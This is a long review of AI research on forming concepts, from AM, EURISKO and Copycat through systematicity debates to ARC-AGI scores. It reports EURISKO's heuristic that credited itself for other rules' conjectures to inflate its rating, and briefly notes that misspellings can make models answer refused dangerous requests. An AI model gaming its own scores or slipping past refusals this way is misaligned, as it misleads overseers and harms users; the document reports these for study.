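AM's definitions were short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language that McCarthy designed. The code for "set of sets", for instance, checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets too. AM could generalise this by replacing "set" with "list" in both places, which gave a test for lists whose members are all lists. It then treated the new code as defining a worthwhile concept, and might later search for examples and patterns.

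In this way, AM got from sets to numbers, arithmetic and prime numbers. Mathematicians already knew all of these concepts. Lenat later attached little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because he had given it the concept of a "bag", a collection that can contain the same item more than once. Bags are the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

After a while AM stopped finding much of interest. Lenat at first put this down to a lack of heuristics suited to the new fields it had opened up, since rules that work for sets may not be much use for number theory. He tried making heuristics another subject for the program to explore, so that it would discover better ones. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper, reports that "time after time, the results were terrible".

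That failure led Lenat to a second explanation, which also covers AM's success. AM had been exploring short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often yields another useful mathematical idea, even when the change is made blindly. Seen this way, he wrote, "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked". As AM built definitions on top of definitions, they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes to code that long rarely produce anything good. His heuristics were even harder to improve this way, because many had parts longer than a page.

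Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, conclude that representation plays a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. They also ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts that such programs discover. The question is awkward for AM because some of the meaning was in Lisp, and some was probably supplied by readers who recognised the prime numbers in its output.

Lenat built EURISKO to try to fix this. He broke the heuristics into small labelled pieces with definite jobs, and over six years the average piece shrank from 60 lines of code to 3. Small changes then started to give sensible results again. EURISKO treated its heuristics as concepts like any others, so it could alter and test them too.

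EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, such as types of weapon and damage, along with a reasonable starting fleet. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small missiles, and it won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

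Lenat said that every morning he went through the night's results, threw out heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. EURISKO had also mostly found loopholes in the rules rather than principles of naval design. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed only 99, and the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

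EURISKO did less well in mathematics, where AM had begun. It started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand over some 500 hours of running. About 200 of these proved interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians might have already exhausted the field, or that he might have represented the mathematics too rigidly.

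One new heuristic in EURISKO quickly reached almost the highest possible usefulness rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a good conjecture. EURISKO could not distinguish a useful idea from one that merely scored well, and Lenat had to put part of the code out of the program's reach.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program AM to illustrate their complaint that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content wasn't always clear. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure", which made them hard to build on. Lenat agreed with their general point, though he wished they had chosen someone else's program, and he conceded that parts of his write-up were sloppy. For example, he explained that the 243 published heuristics corresponded to about 150 in the actual code, some of them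 very big, because he had sometimes coded several as one.

If outsiders can't tell which rules produced AM's results, they can't tell whether AM found the primes or whether Lenat's rules more or less led it to them. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, counted AM a success because it behaved in interesting and novel ways, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat did try to explain AM's successes and failures, which Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, called something of a novelty in a field that usually dropped projects after a few good examples. But Lenat admitted that his explanation was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he used them to explain.

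### Mapping one situation onto another

AM and EURISKO made new concepts within a subject. Other researchers worked on programs that could carry an idea from one subject to another, as in the bridge loan example. The best-known is the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner developed in the 1980s from Gentner's theory of analogy. In her theory, a good analogy matches relations rather than surface features, especially relations that form a connected system.

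Mitchell explains how SME compares the solar system with an atom. Someone first writes both down as logical statements, such as that the planet revolves around the sun, that the sun is yellow, or that one fact causes another. SME then pairs statements that use the same relation. Both descriptions contain "revolves around", so SME pairs the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus, which fill the same places in that relation. It combines the pairs into the largest consistent sets it can, with each item matched to only one other, and scores each set. A set built around a causal relation scores higher than one made of isolated facts. SME leaves out the sun's colour because nothing in the atom corresponds to it.

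Andrew Lovett and colleagues used SME as one part of a system for solving Raven's matrices, which are three-by-three grids of figures with one missing and a set of answers to choose from. The system compared neighbouring figures in each of the top two rows to find how they changed, compared the two rows to find a more general pattern, and then tested which answer would make the third row fit that pattern. It solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of the test.

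SME had plenty of help. People had already divided the pictures into separate objects, and another program, CogSketch, described them using a fixed list of attributes and relations such as size, rotation and "inside". A second fixed list gave the kinds of change that could occur along a row, and some types of problem had their own special procedures. The score of 56 out of 60 is therefore good evidence that SME can find a pattern once somebody has described the figures in suitable terms, but it is little evidence of how a machine might arrive at those terms.

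Later neural networks learned from the raw images, without such lists, but they could then use the shortcuts that Mitchell objected to. In one collection of 70,000 Raven-style puzzles, each wrong answer differed from the right one in a single feature. Hu and colleagues, whose work Mitchell describes, trained a network on the answer choices alone, without the puzzles. It still got about 90% right, presumably by picking the answer that had most in common with the others. With Lovett's system, you can at least read the lists to see what the designers supplied.

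### Copycat

Mitchell and her doctoral supervisor, Douglas Hofstadter, thought SME left out the most important part of making an analogy, which is working out how to see the two situations. Their program Copycat, from the 1980s, solves letter puzzles like those Mitchell later gave GPT-3. For example, if **abc** changes to **abd**, what does **ppqqrrss** change to?

Copycat has a network of concepts, such as "successor", "letter" and "group", with links that show how closely related they are. A workspace holds its current interpretation of the puzzle. Many small routines, which Mitchell calls perceptual agents, add pieces to the interpretation or remove them, partly at random. A number called the temperature measures how poorly the pieces fit together, and the higher it is, the more randomly the agents act.

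At the start, nothing fits and the temperature is high. One agent may detect that **b** follows **a**, another that **c** became **d**, and another that the two **p**s are the same. Finding the pair of **p**s activates the concept "group", which triggers more agents to look for groups, and they find **qq**, **rr** and **ss**. These groups run in alphabetical order, as **a**, **b** and **c** do. An agent can now match **c**, the last letter of the first string, with **ss**, the last group of the other, by letting "letter" turn into "group". Hofstadter called this a conceptual slippage. The change from **abc** to **abd** was "replace the last letter with its successor". The slippage turns this into "replace the last group with its successor", so the answer is **ppqqrrtt**. The parts now fit together, so the temperature has dropped and the agents act less randomly.

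A more literal solver would change only the final letter and answer **ppqqrrst**. Copycat avoids this because trying to match the strings affects how it represents them. The string **srqp** runs backwards through the alphabet, so "successor" slips to "predecessor" and the answer is **srqo**.

Mitchell objects to SME on the grounds that people don't finish describing a situation before they start comparing it with another. Her example is Joe Biden's remark that he was a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. Someone could represent the Golden Gate Bridge as an object, an attribute of an object, or a relation connecting the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County. If Biden's bridge is a relation between two things, himself and the future generation, SME won't match it with a relation between three. Whether SME finds the analogy therefore depends on how someone chose to represent each bridge.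 She also doubts that SME's search, which considers every plausible pairing, could handle much larger descriptions.

Gentner's side replied that SME had only ever modeled the mapping step, and that separating this step from the rest let the same program work on physics, stories or Raven's matrices, with other programs supplying the descriptions. Some versions could also revise a description when the first match was poor, although Mitchell says that in the published examples nearly all the describing happened beforehand. The SME researchers also objected that calling analogy a kind of perception was too vague to be a technical proposal, and that a program for letter strings was weak evidence about analogy in general.

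Mitchell co-wrote Copycat, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but she is open about its faults. She and Hofstadter built its network of concepts by hand, and the program could stretch those concepts but never learn a permanent new one. Someone had to give it both situations to compare, whereas people often have to remember a similar case themselves. The design was complicated, and she calls its tuning somewhat ad hoc.

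I think she is right that descriptions should be able to change during the comparison, and Copycat shows that a program can do this. But it could choose only from options that she and Hofstadter had provided, so the two programs differ less in where their vocabulary comes from than the dispute suggests.

### Characters as small programs

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the pen-moving program that did best in the Omniglot challenge, learned much more of its vocabulary. Brenden Lake and colleagues published it in 2015. To invent a character, BPL selects the number of pen strokes, divides each stroke into smaller movements taken from a library, and sets how the strokes join. Running the resulting drawing procedure again with small variations, like those in a person's handwriting, produces another example of the same character.

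BPL learned its library of movements, and how often each one occurs, from 30 alphabets. This training data included records of how people had moved the pen as well as the finished images. It then had to recognise new characters. In the test, it saw an image *t* and had to find the same character among 20 from one alphabet. For each candidate *c*, it estimated how probable *t* would be if the two were the same character, using Bayes' rule:

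P(*t* | *c*) = P(*c* | *t*) P(*t*) / P(*c*)

To estimate P(*c* | *t*), BPL searched for a drawing procedure that could have produced *t*, then checked how well it could adjust that procedure to produce *c*. Dividing by P(*c*) kept BPL from favouring a candidate merely because its shape was common. P(*t*) was the same for all 20 candidates, so it didn't affect the choice.

BPL did at least as well as people on this test, and it could also draw convincing new examples of a character. No earlier program in this group had been compared so directly with people on two different uses of the same concept. But Lake and his colleagues had decided that characters are made of strokes and strokes of smaller movements, and they had chosen which relations could join the strokes. Those are excellent assumptions for handwriting, and it isn't obvious what would replace them for a concept like "loan".

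By the time of the 2019 progress report, other researchers had mostly taken up only one of the five Omniglot tasks, recognising a character from a single example. This is probably partly because recognition produces a single accuracy figure, which makes it easy to use as a benchmark. The task also suited meta-learning, in which a neural network practises on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. Lake and his colleagues' larger aim, a single concept that serves many purposes, is much harder to score.

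### Why these programs don't add up to a trend

All these programs worked in small domains, and most of them rearranged a vocabulary that people had given them. Rearranging a vocabulary can produce worthwhile concepts, as when mathematicians define prime numbers in terms of multiplication. It becomes a problem when the designers choose the vocabulary with the answers in mind, or when the program can't extend the vocabulary and stops producing new concepts. AM had the second problem. The first is harder to detect, because a well-chosen vocabulary can make a program seem more capable than it is.

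Bongard problems show how much this can matter. Each one has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find the concept that separates them, such as large and small. Mikhail Bongard published 100 of them as a challenge to AI. Mitchell describes three attempts:

- In 1996, Saito and Nakano's program solved 41, starting from logical formulas that people had written to describe the pictures.
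- In 2006, Harry Foundalis's program reliably solved about 10, starting from the raw images.
- Later, Depeweg and colleagues' program also started from raw images and solved 35, but it used a list of shapes and relations that they had chosen because these often occur in Bongard problems. The list could express the answers to only 39 of the 100.

Those scores mainly reflect how much help each program had, so their sharp fall between 1996 and 2006 and later near-recovery are poor evidence of how AI's ability to form concepts changed. Foundalis's 10 may well be the most impressive of the three.

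This evidence comes from a single set of problems. The better-known programs have no set of problems in common, and Mitchell says general progress is difficult to assess because researchers built and tested each system on its own domain. The sample is also skewed, since people remember AM and Copycat because they did something striking, and there is no count of the attempts that failed. The end of a project also doesn't show that its approach had reached a limit. Sometimes the researchers just moved on, as Dietterich complained.

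Case studies can show that something is possible, but not how fast the field was moving. COBWEB shows that a program can form a category that nobody gave it, and Copycat shows that one can change how it interprets a situation partway through comparing it with another. BPL came more than twenty years after Copycat and learned far more from data, but they can't be compared on a single score because Copycat solves letter puzzles, BPL reads handwriting, and neither can do the other's task.

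## Arguments about whether learning from data can produce concepts

Unlike those programs, a neural network gets almost no vocabulary from its designers, so it can have concepts only if training can provide them. People on both sides have tried to settle this by argument, and some of the arguments are old enough to check against what networks later did.

### Percepts and concepts

In 2017 one sceptic of neural networks argued that they could learn percepts but probably not concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble one another by some measure, such as all the small images whose pixels roughly match a stick figure. A concept has to keep its meaning when the data describe the world in a different way. Suppose a system's camera switches from images 64 pixels square to ones 128 pixels square. None of the new images would belong to a cluster of the old ones, but "man" should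 still mean the same thing, and "all men are mortal" should still be true.

The argument runs as follows:

- Human-level intelligence requires reasoning with quantified statements, which are about "all" or "some" things of a kind, and this requires concepts.
- A neural network is a restricted kind of probabilistic model. Training one amounts to looking for the connection strengths that make the data most likely.
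- Nobody knows a general, coherent way to give probabilities to quantified statements and update them, partly because nobody knows how to divide raw data into things such as men.
- So nobody knows how to make a neural network do this, and human-level AI will need a breakthrough in people's understanding of concepts. Bigger versions of the existing networks won't be enough.

The word "restricted" is less of a problem than it seems. Some methods work on a restricted class of models and fail on the general one. For example, one method calculates probabilities by passing numbers between neighbouring parts of a model, and its answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the connections form no loops. The sceptic acknowledged that neural networks might be another easier case. Coherence is also a stricter standard than people meet, since they reason about all men without having consistent probabilities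 for every such statement.

The sceptic's argument depends mostly on the step from "nobody knows how to represent objects" to "training won't find a way". The sceptic recognised this, and argued that anyone who thinks existing methods are enough must believe that networks will work out how to represent objects without any person understanding how. A robot learning to cross a room, for example, would have to form the concepts "chair" and "table" by itself, and perhaps learn that dropped things fall.

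The sceptic doubted this for two reasons. Networks that recognise images work partly because their designers knew something about vision, such as that natural images are mostly smooth. And in biology, bigger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably led to more successful drugs. Neither reason is very strong. Evolution produced brains that use concepts without anyone understanding how, so understanding isn't always needed first. Researchers also learn little from each failure in a drug screen, while training uses every error to adjust the network.

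Later results count against this step. Claude 3 Sonnet developed a Golden Gate Bridge feature that no one designed, and the feature responds to both text and pictures. A sentence and a photograph have far less in common than two sizes of photograph, so the feature does fairly well on the 2017 criterion for a concept. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that language models' work on mathematics resembles human symbolic reasoning, although neither their design nor their training explicitly encourages them to represent or manipulate symbols.

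The sceptic also thought it very unlikely that AI could reach human level without at least minor advances, such as new network designs. This milder prediction looks right, because language models depend on the transformer, a 2017 design that lets the processing at one position in a text draw directly on information at other positions. But the transformer did not come with a theory of what concepts are, which the sceptic argued people would need first.

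### Systematicity

An older argument is about how concepts combine. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and used it to argue against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. They contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but this never happens to native speakers.

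Their reasoning has four steps:

- The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody has a "punctate" mind, capable of seventy-four unrelated thoughts and nothing else.
- This is just what one would expect if thoughts have parts, as sentences have words. The two thoughts about John and the girl use the same parts in different places.
- Nothing about a neural network requires its representations to have parts. A network could represent John loving the girl and be unable to represent the reverse.
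- So the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought. At most, a network is the machinery on which a system of symbols runs.

They exempted vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". The argument is therefore about combining concepts that a mind already has. It gives no reason to doubt that a network could acquire the concepts themselves, one at a time.

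*Connectionism and the language of thought* presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. Networks that only associate unstructured items can't explain much of thinking, while networks that process structured items merely implement a symbol system and add nothing new to psychology. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement.

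Only the first half of the dilemma, that training may fail to make networks behave systematically, is a problem for AI. If a neural network ran a symbol system, some psychologists would be disappointed, but the machine could still think about John and the girl.

### Lake and Baroni's experiment

For decades, networks did badly on tests of this. Then Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Brenden Lake had earlier led the Omniglot project. He and Marco Baroni gave 25 people and a network the same invented language, in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. Everyone saw 14 examples, along these lines:

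| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

They then had to carry out ten new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug". The word "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so the answer is blue followed by green, red, green. People had to work out from the examples what "kiki" did and in what order to apply the words.

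The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated language, examples and questions. They kept the language from the human experiment out of this training. They froze these numbers during the test, so the network could use the examples only as input.

People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from picking its answers at random, in proportion to the probability it assigned to each. When it always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right. The network also made some of the same kinds of errors as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had put humanlike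 errors into its training at about the rate people made them.

Lake and Baroni also used SCAN, a standard test in which a network turns commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in the training data, and the network must handle commands like "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training failed 99.27% of the time, and one with meta-learning failed 0.22% of the time. This is good evidence that practice can produce systematic behaviour in a network with no special machinery for symbols. But when the commands required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the network with meta-learning failed every time. It also failed completely on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni said that the method doesn't automatically handle kinds of generalisation that the network hasn't practised.

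*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. Of these, 179 used a combination of rules that had already appeared in training, if one ignores which word goes with which colour or rule. The network could therefore have remembered the combination and only had to work out the new labels. It also did badly on a few of these languages. On the worst, it had a success rate of 41% and tended to confuse a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times".

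Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the language from the human experiment but wrote 100 new questions. They tried each question with every pairing of words and colours, since changing the pairing shouldn't affect the difficulty. The network they tested, the version with the most systematic training, was right every time on 51 questions, some of the time on 24 and never on the other 25. In one question, the examples showed one of the colours only by itself. The network scored 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

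The rules in training had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something three times, but not for repeating it nine times, or even once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, though it had trained on three and five. They didn't test people, so the comparison with humans is incomplete, but it is hard to imagine a person who understands "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

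Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that better scores wouldn't have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of systematicity. In a language with only four sentences, for *a* and *b* each loving themselves or each other, a machine with a list of all four would make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why a mind that has one of the sentences should have the rest. They are right that this was the original question. The lack of an explanation also matters to an engineer who cares only whether the machine has gaps, because nobody can say in advance where the gaps will be, such as the one Lake and Baroni's network had at "yellow".

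The tests may also leave out much of what makes combining things hard. A command in SCAN specifies which actions to take. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) showed networks two six-by-six grids of digits and asked for a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn one grid into the other. Moves can cancel or hide each other's effects. The largest of their seven transformers solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles, but only 55.3% of a set with more of these interactions, and 15.8% of the hardest third of that set. When the researchers limited the interactions, or gave the network every move but the last, it did about as well as on ordinary puzzles. These networks had at most 88 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a leading language model, and the larger ones did much better. The results are therefore better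 evidence about the usual tests than about what AI could do in 2026.

### Whether networks contain symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) inferred from what people can do that people have symbols in their heads. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference no longer works if networks without built-in symbols can do the same things.

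Their evidence comes largely from language models. These models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. Even with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. People are also less systematic than the classic argument assumed. Like language models, they let their beliefs about the world interfere with their judgement of whether an argument is valid.

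Griffiths and colleagues admit that a gap remains between language models and people. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Language models also learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on only a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive. The comparison therefore supports the claim that learning can produce these abilities, but not the claim that networks learn them as people do.

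Similar behaviour doesn't show what is happening inside the network. A network that only added its codes for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would encode "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks avoid this by binding each word to a role, such as subject or object. They wrote an equation that encodes a sentence as a sum of word-and-role pairs, and fitted it to a network's internal states. When they replaced those states with the equation's output, the network's behaviour barely changed.

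They could also use the equation to edit a network's representation of a sentence. Given "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the other role, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In GPT-OSS, a freely downloadable language model from OpenAI, such edits worked about 90% of the time. For most of the networks, the equation also worked on word-and-role pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it, which would have been impossible if the network stored every pair separately.

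McCoy and colleagues use these results to argue for a position between two older ones. "Eliminativists" think the success of networks shows that theories of the mind can do without symbols. "Implementationalists", including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think a network can match a symbol system only by containing one. McCoy and colleagues prefer "limitivism", the view that networks only closely approximate symbol systems. The failed edits fit this view, although an imperfect equation could also explain some of them. The tests covered narrow tasks, and the researchers had to guess the roles beforehand. One of the researchers, Paul Smolensky, had proposed this kind of encoding in the 1980s as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, so he has a stake in finding it. But he had proposed designing it into networks, and these networks developed it through training.

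This is a good reply to the objection that networks only associate things. But it doesn't show that any kind of data would be enough, because the language models learned from text, mathematics and computer code, all of which people had already put into symbols.

### Language as a store of concepts

Lupyan et al. think that the abstractions already stored in language explain much of language models' success. Very few people could invent words for numbers, but almost everyone learns them easily, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even if they live among people who count. A network can predict the next word well in recipes, quarrels and scientific papers only if it recovers much of the structure that led people to write those words. Language models predict text very well, so Lupyan et al. conclude that the models have recovered many of the concepts behind it.

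In *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), McClelland suggested that networks would have to learn to use the tools of thought that people have invented. He added that they would also need to pursue goals and solve problems explicitly, as scientists and mathematicians do.

The argument assumes that good prediction requires the concepts, which is doubtful. Training rewards a network for recovering structure only as far as this reduces its errors, and a shortcut that works on nearly all text earns nearly the same reward. The models that correctly defined a concept and then failed to apply it may have learned such shortcuts. Still, the argument can be tested. Lupyan et al. expect AI trained without language to manage the kinds of intelligence animals have, but to struggle with analogy and with understanding other minds.

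In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT and one of the Omniglot researchers, points out that mice and infants deal sensibly with situations they have never met, without language or huge amounts of data. He infers that minds begin with the ability to model the world, and that language later extends it. He thinks a system that starts with patterns in text and is supposed to get everything else from them reverses this order, and that this is why its abilities are so uneven. He cites OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which in December 2025 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American contest for high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

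His best evidence concerns towers of blocks. A study from January 2025 found that language models that accept images could name the blocks' colours but did poorly at matching people's judgements of whether a tower would stand. An older program, which needed no training on towers, matched those judgements closely by building a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and simulating the next few moments. Tenenbaum and his colleagues later had a language model translate written descriptions, such as "a tall stack of red blocks", into code for a similar simulation. They asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table, and the simulations predicted people's answers almost as well as when the program worked from pictures.

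Both studies measured agreement with people, not accuracy about the blocks, and the language models in the first study are nearly two years old. Tenenbaum also raises a serious problem for his own approach. In each domain where it works well, scientists wrote at least part of the code that models the world, but children learn without anyone writing such code for them. The same difficulty limited Copycat and the Structure-Mapping Engine.

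His group's newer prototype tries to avoid it by building a small model for each situation. Given the results of several canoe races, the prototype estimates each athlete's strength. If it is then told that one of them has just had an energy drink, it adds a new cause to its model and revises the estimate. Its answers were closer to people's than those of a language model alone. But a language model also supplies the prototype's background knowledge about strength, effort and energy drinks, and writes the code. So the prototype takes its concepts from language, much as Lupyan et al. would expect, while another part of the system weighs the probabilities.

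The two sides are therefore closer than Tenenbaum's title suggests. Lupyan et al. don't deny that animals can think without language, and the example of mice shows only that some models of the world don't need it. The two sides still disagree about whether prediction also teaches a network to reason well with the concepts it learns from text. Tenenbaum's evidence suggests that in 2025 it often hadn't, at least for reasoning about falling blocks.

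### Whether slow concept learning matters

Some people accept that language models learn new concepts slowly but think this hardly matters. They argue that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly. By the time one is important in practice, people have explained it in many books and articles, and the next model can learn it from them. Humans, too, probably need weeks or months to fully absorb a new way of thinking. A system that used existing concepts very well could therefore achieve a lot, perhaps even improve itself. It could also compensate for its slow learning by proposing a concept, running simulations with it, checking them against reality, and training on the ones that matched.

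This is plausible for most office work. It is weaker for research, where somebody has to have the idea before anyone can write the articles. Such ideas are no less important for being rare, since a single concept can change which questions researchers across a field are able to ask. The argument also assumes that models already use existing concepts skilfully, which its critics deny. They think a model that can state an idea but can't find new instances of it, or revise it when new facts come in, doesn't really have the idea. The proposed workaround is itself a way of forming concepts, so anyone who relies on it concedes that the ability to form them matters.

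People also disagree about what would count as new. Some think creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, with better building blocks and a more efficient search. Others reply that a combination such as "red and smaller than a microwave" is only trivially new, unlike angular momentum, the physical quantity that keeps a spinning top turning. One proposed experiment would remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data and test whether the model could learn to use the idea from a few examples.

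It is hard to decide what to remove from the training data. Physicists now usually define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying two directed quantities, but they knew a good deal about angular momentum before anyone explicitly developed the cross product. Leaving the cross product in may give away most of the answer, but removing it and everything that depends on it may require the model to redo the work of several generations. Most important concepts have a similar history, so a test of concept formation has to specify what the learner started with.

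### What arguments like these can settle

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted in 1988 that a neural network could run a symbol system. The question was therefore whether training would find a network that combines concepts as people do, not whether such a network was possible. A single trained network with some ability is enough to refute the claim that training can't produce that ability, and this is how the Golden Gate feature counts against the 2017 argument. Proving that training can't produce an ability is much harder. It requires ruling out every method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it isn't enough that nobody currently knows how to do it.

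Neither kind of argument implies a date for a breakthrough. The sceptic of 2017 counted anything under about a hundred years as a short time for AI to reach human level, and the same premises would have been consistent with a breakthrough the following year or eighty years later. Lupyan et al. may be right that text contains the concepts, but we can't infer from this how much text or computing power a network needs to recover them. Even the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods backed by more computing power tend to outperform other methods eventually, is a generalisation from the history of AI and doesn't specify how long this will take.

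## Scores on puzzles that require inferring a new rule

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The set grew into a series called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which has become the best-known test of this ability. General-purpose models scored zero on the first version in 2020, and by November 2026 the best of them were close to full marks on all three versions. The tests and the conditions for taking them changed over that period, so the scores need careful interpretation.

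Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, in April 2024. It accepts donations from AI companies but says donors get no access to its hidden puzzles and no influence over what it publishes. Melanie Mitchell sits on the academic panel that reviews its methods.

### How the grid puzzles work

A puzzle in version 1 shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. Each puzzle has its own unstated rule, which turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then sees one more starting grid and has to produce the grid that results from applying the rule.

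Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most real ones:

1. A grid with four rows is black except for a red cell in the top row. In the second grid, the red cell is in the bottom row of the same column.
2. A blue cell starts in the second row and also ends in the bottom row. This rules out "move down three rows".
3. A green cell starts in the top row, with a grey cell at the bottom of its column. The green cell ends just above the grey one, which rules out "move to the bottom row".
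4. The test grid has six rows and six columns. One column has a yellow cell in the top row and another in the third row.

The rule "coloured cells fall until something stops them" fits all three examples, so the answer has yellow cells in the bottom two rows of that column. Solvers get two tries, and a try earns no credit unless all 36 cells are right. The shortcut that spoiled the Raven-style puzzles doesn't work here, because there are no answer choices to compare.

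To solve this puzzle, you need to know that things can fall and block each other. Chollet calls such basics "Core Knowledge". They include ideas about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goals, which people have from early childhood. The puzzles avoid language and school knowledge so that a solver can't win just by having read more. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the series as a measure of few-shot generalization on novel tasks. Solving such a puzzle is concept learning, because the designer already had the rule and a solver can find it by combining ideas it already has.

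A right answer doesn't show which ideas the solver combined. A program could also solve the invented puzzle by packing each column's coloured cells together at the bottom, without using the ideas of falling or blocking. This rule and the falling rule would give different answers only in cases such as a grey cell fixed halfway up a column, which would block the cells above it. Researchers built ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, to look for such differences.

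ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for anyone to practise on and withholds others. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties see the fully private set. By default, models can't search the web or run code during the tests.

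### Scores on versions 1 and 2

For years, language models could hardly solve these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% on version 1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024). Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, usually called o3-preview, scored 75.7% on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of o3 on 100 semi-private and 400 public puzzles, at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. On the semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%, solving about 12 more puzzles.

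OpenAI had trained o3-preview on the public training puzzles, which is allowed. The hidden puzzles have different rules, but the model had practised the format, which may explain part of the jump from 5%. Chollet still saw "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". Mitchell had predicted in 2023 that GPT-type models would not soon solve these puzzles. Whether o3-preview proved her wrong depends on whether a reasoning model counts as "GPT-type", and Chollet's wording suggests he would not have counted it as one.

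Usable scores were harder to get from the models OpenAI released the following April. At its highest effort setting, the smaller model, o4-mini, returned answers to only 29 of the 100 semi-private puzzles, and ARC Prize warned against reporting its accuracy on those. The puzzles it finished were probably easier than the rest.

By then ARC Prize had introduced version 2, in March 2025. It has the same format but more complicated rules, and Chollet and colleagues tested it on people to check that they could still solve it. The invented puzzle would be closer to version 2 if the cells fell towards whichever edge had a coloured border and changed colour when they landed on another cell. The solver would have to find several rules and work out how they interact.

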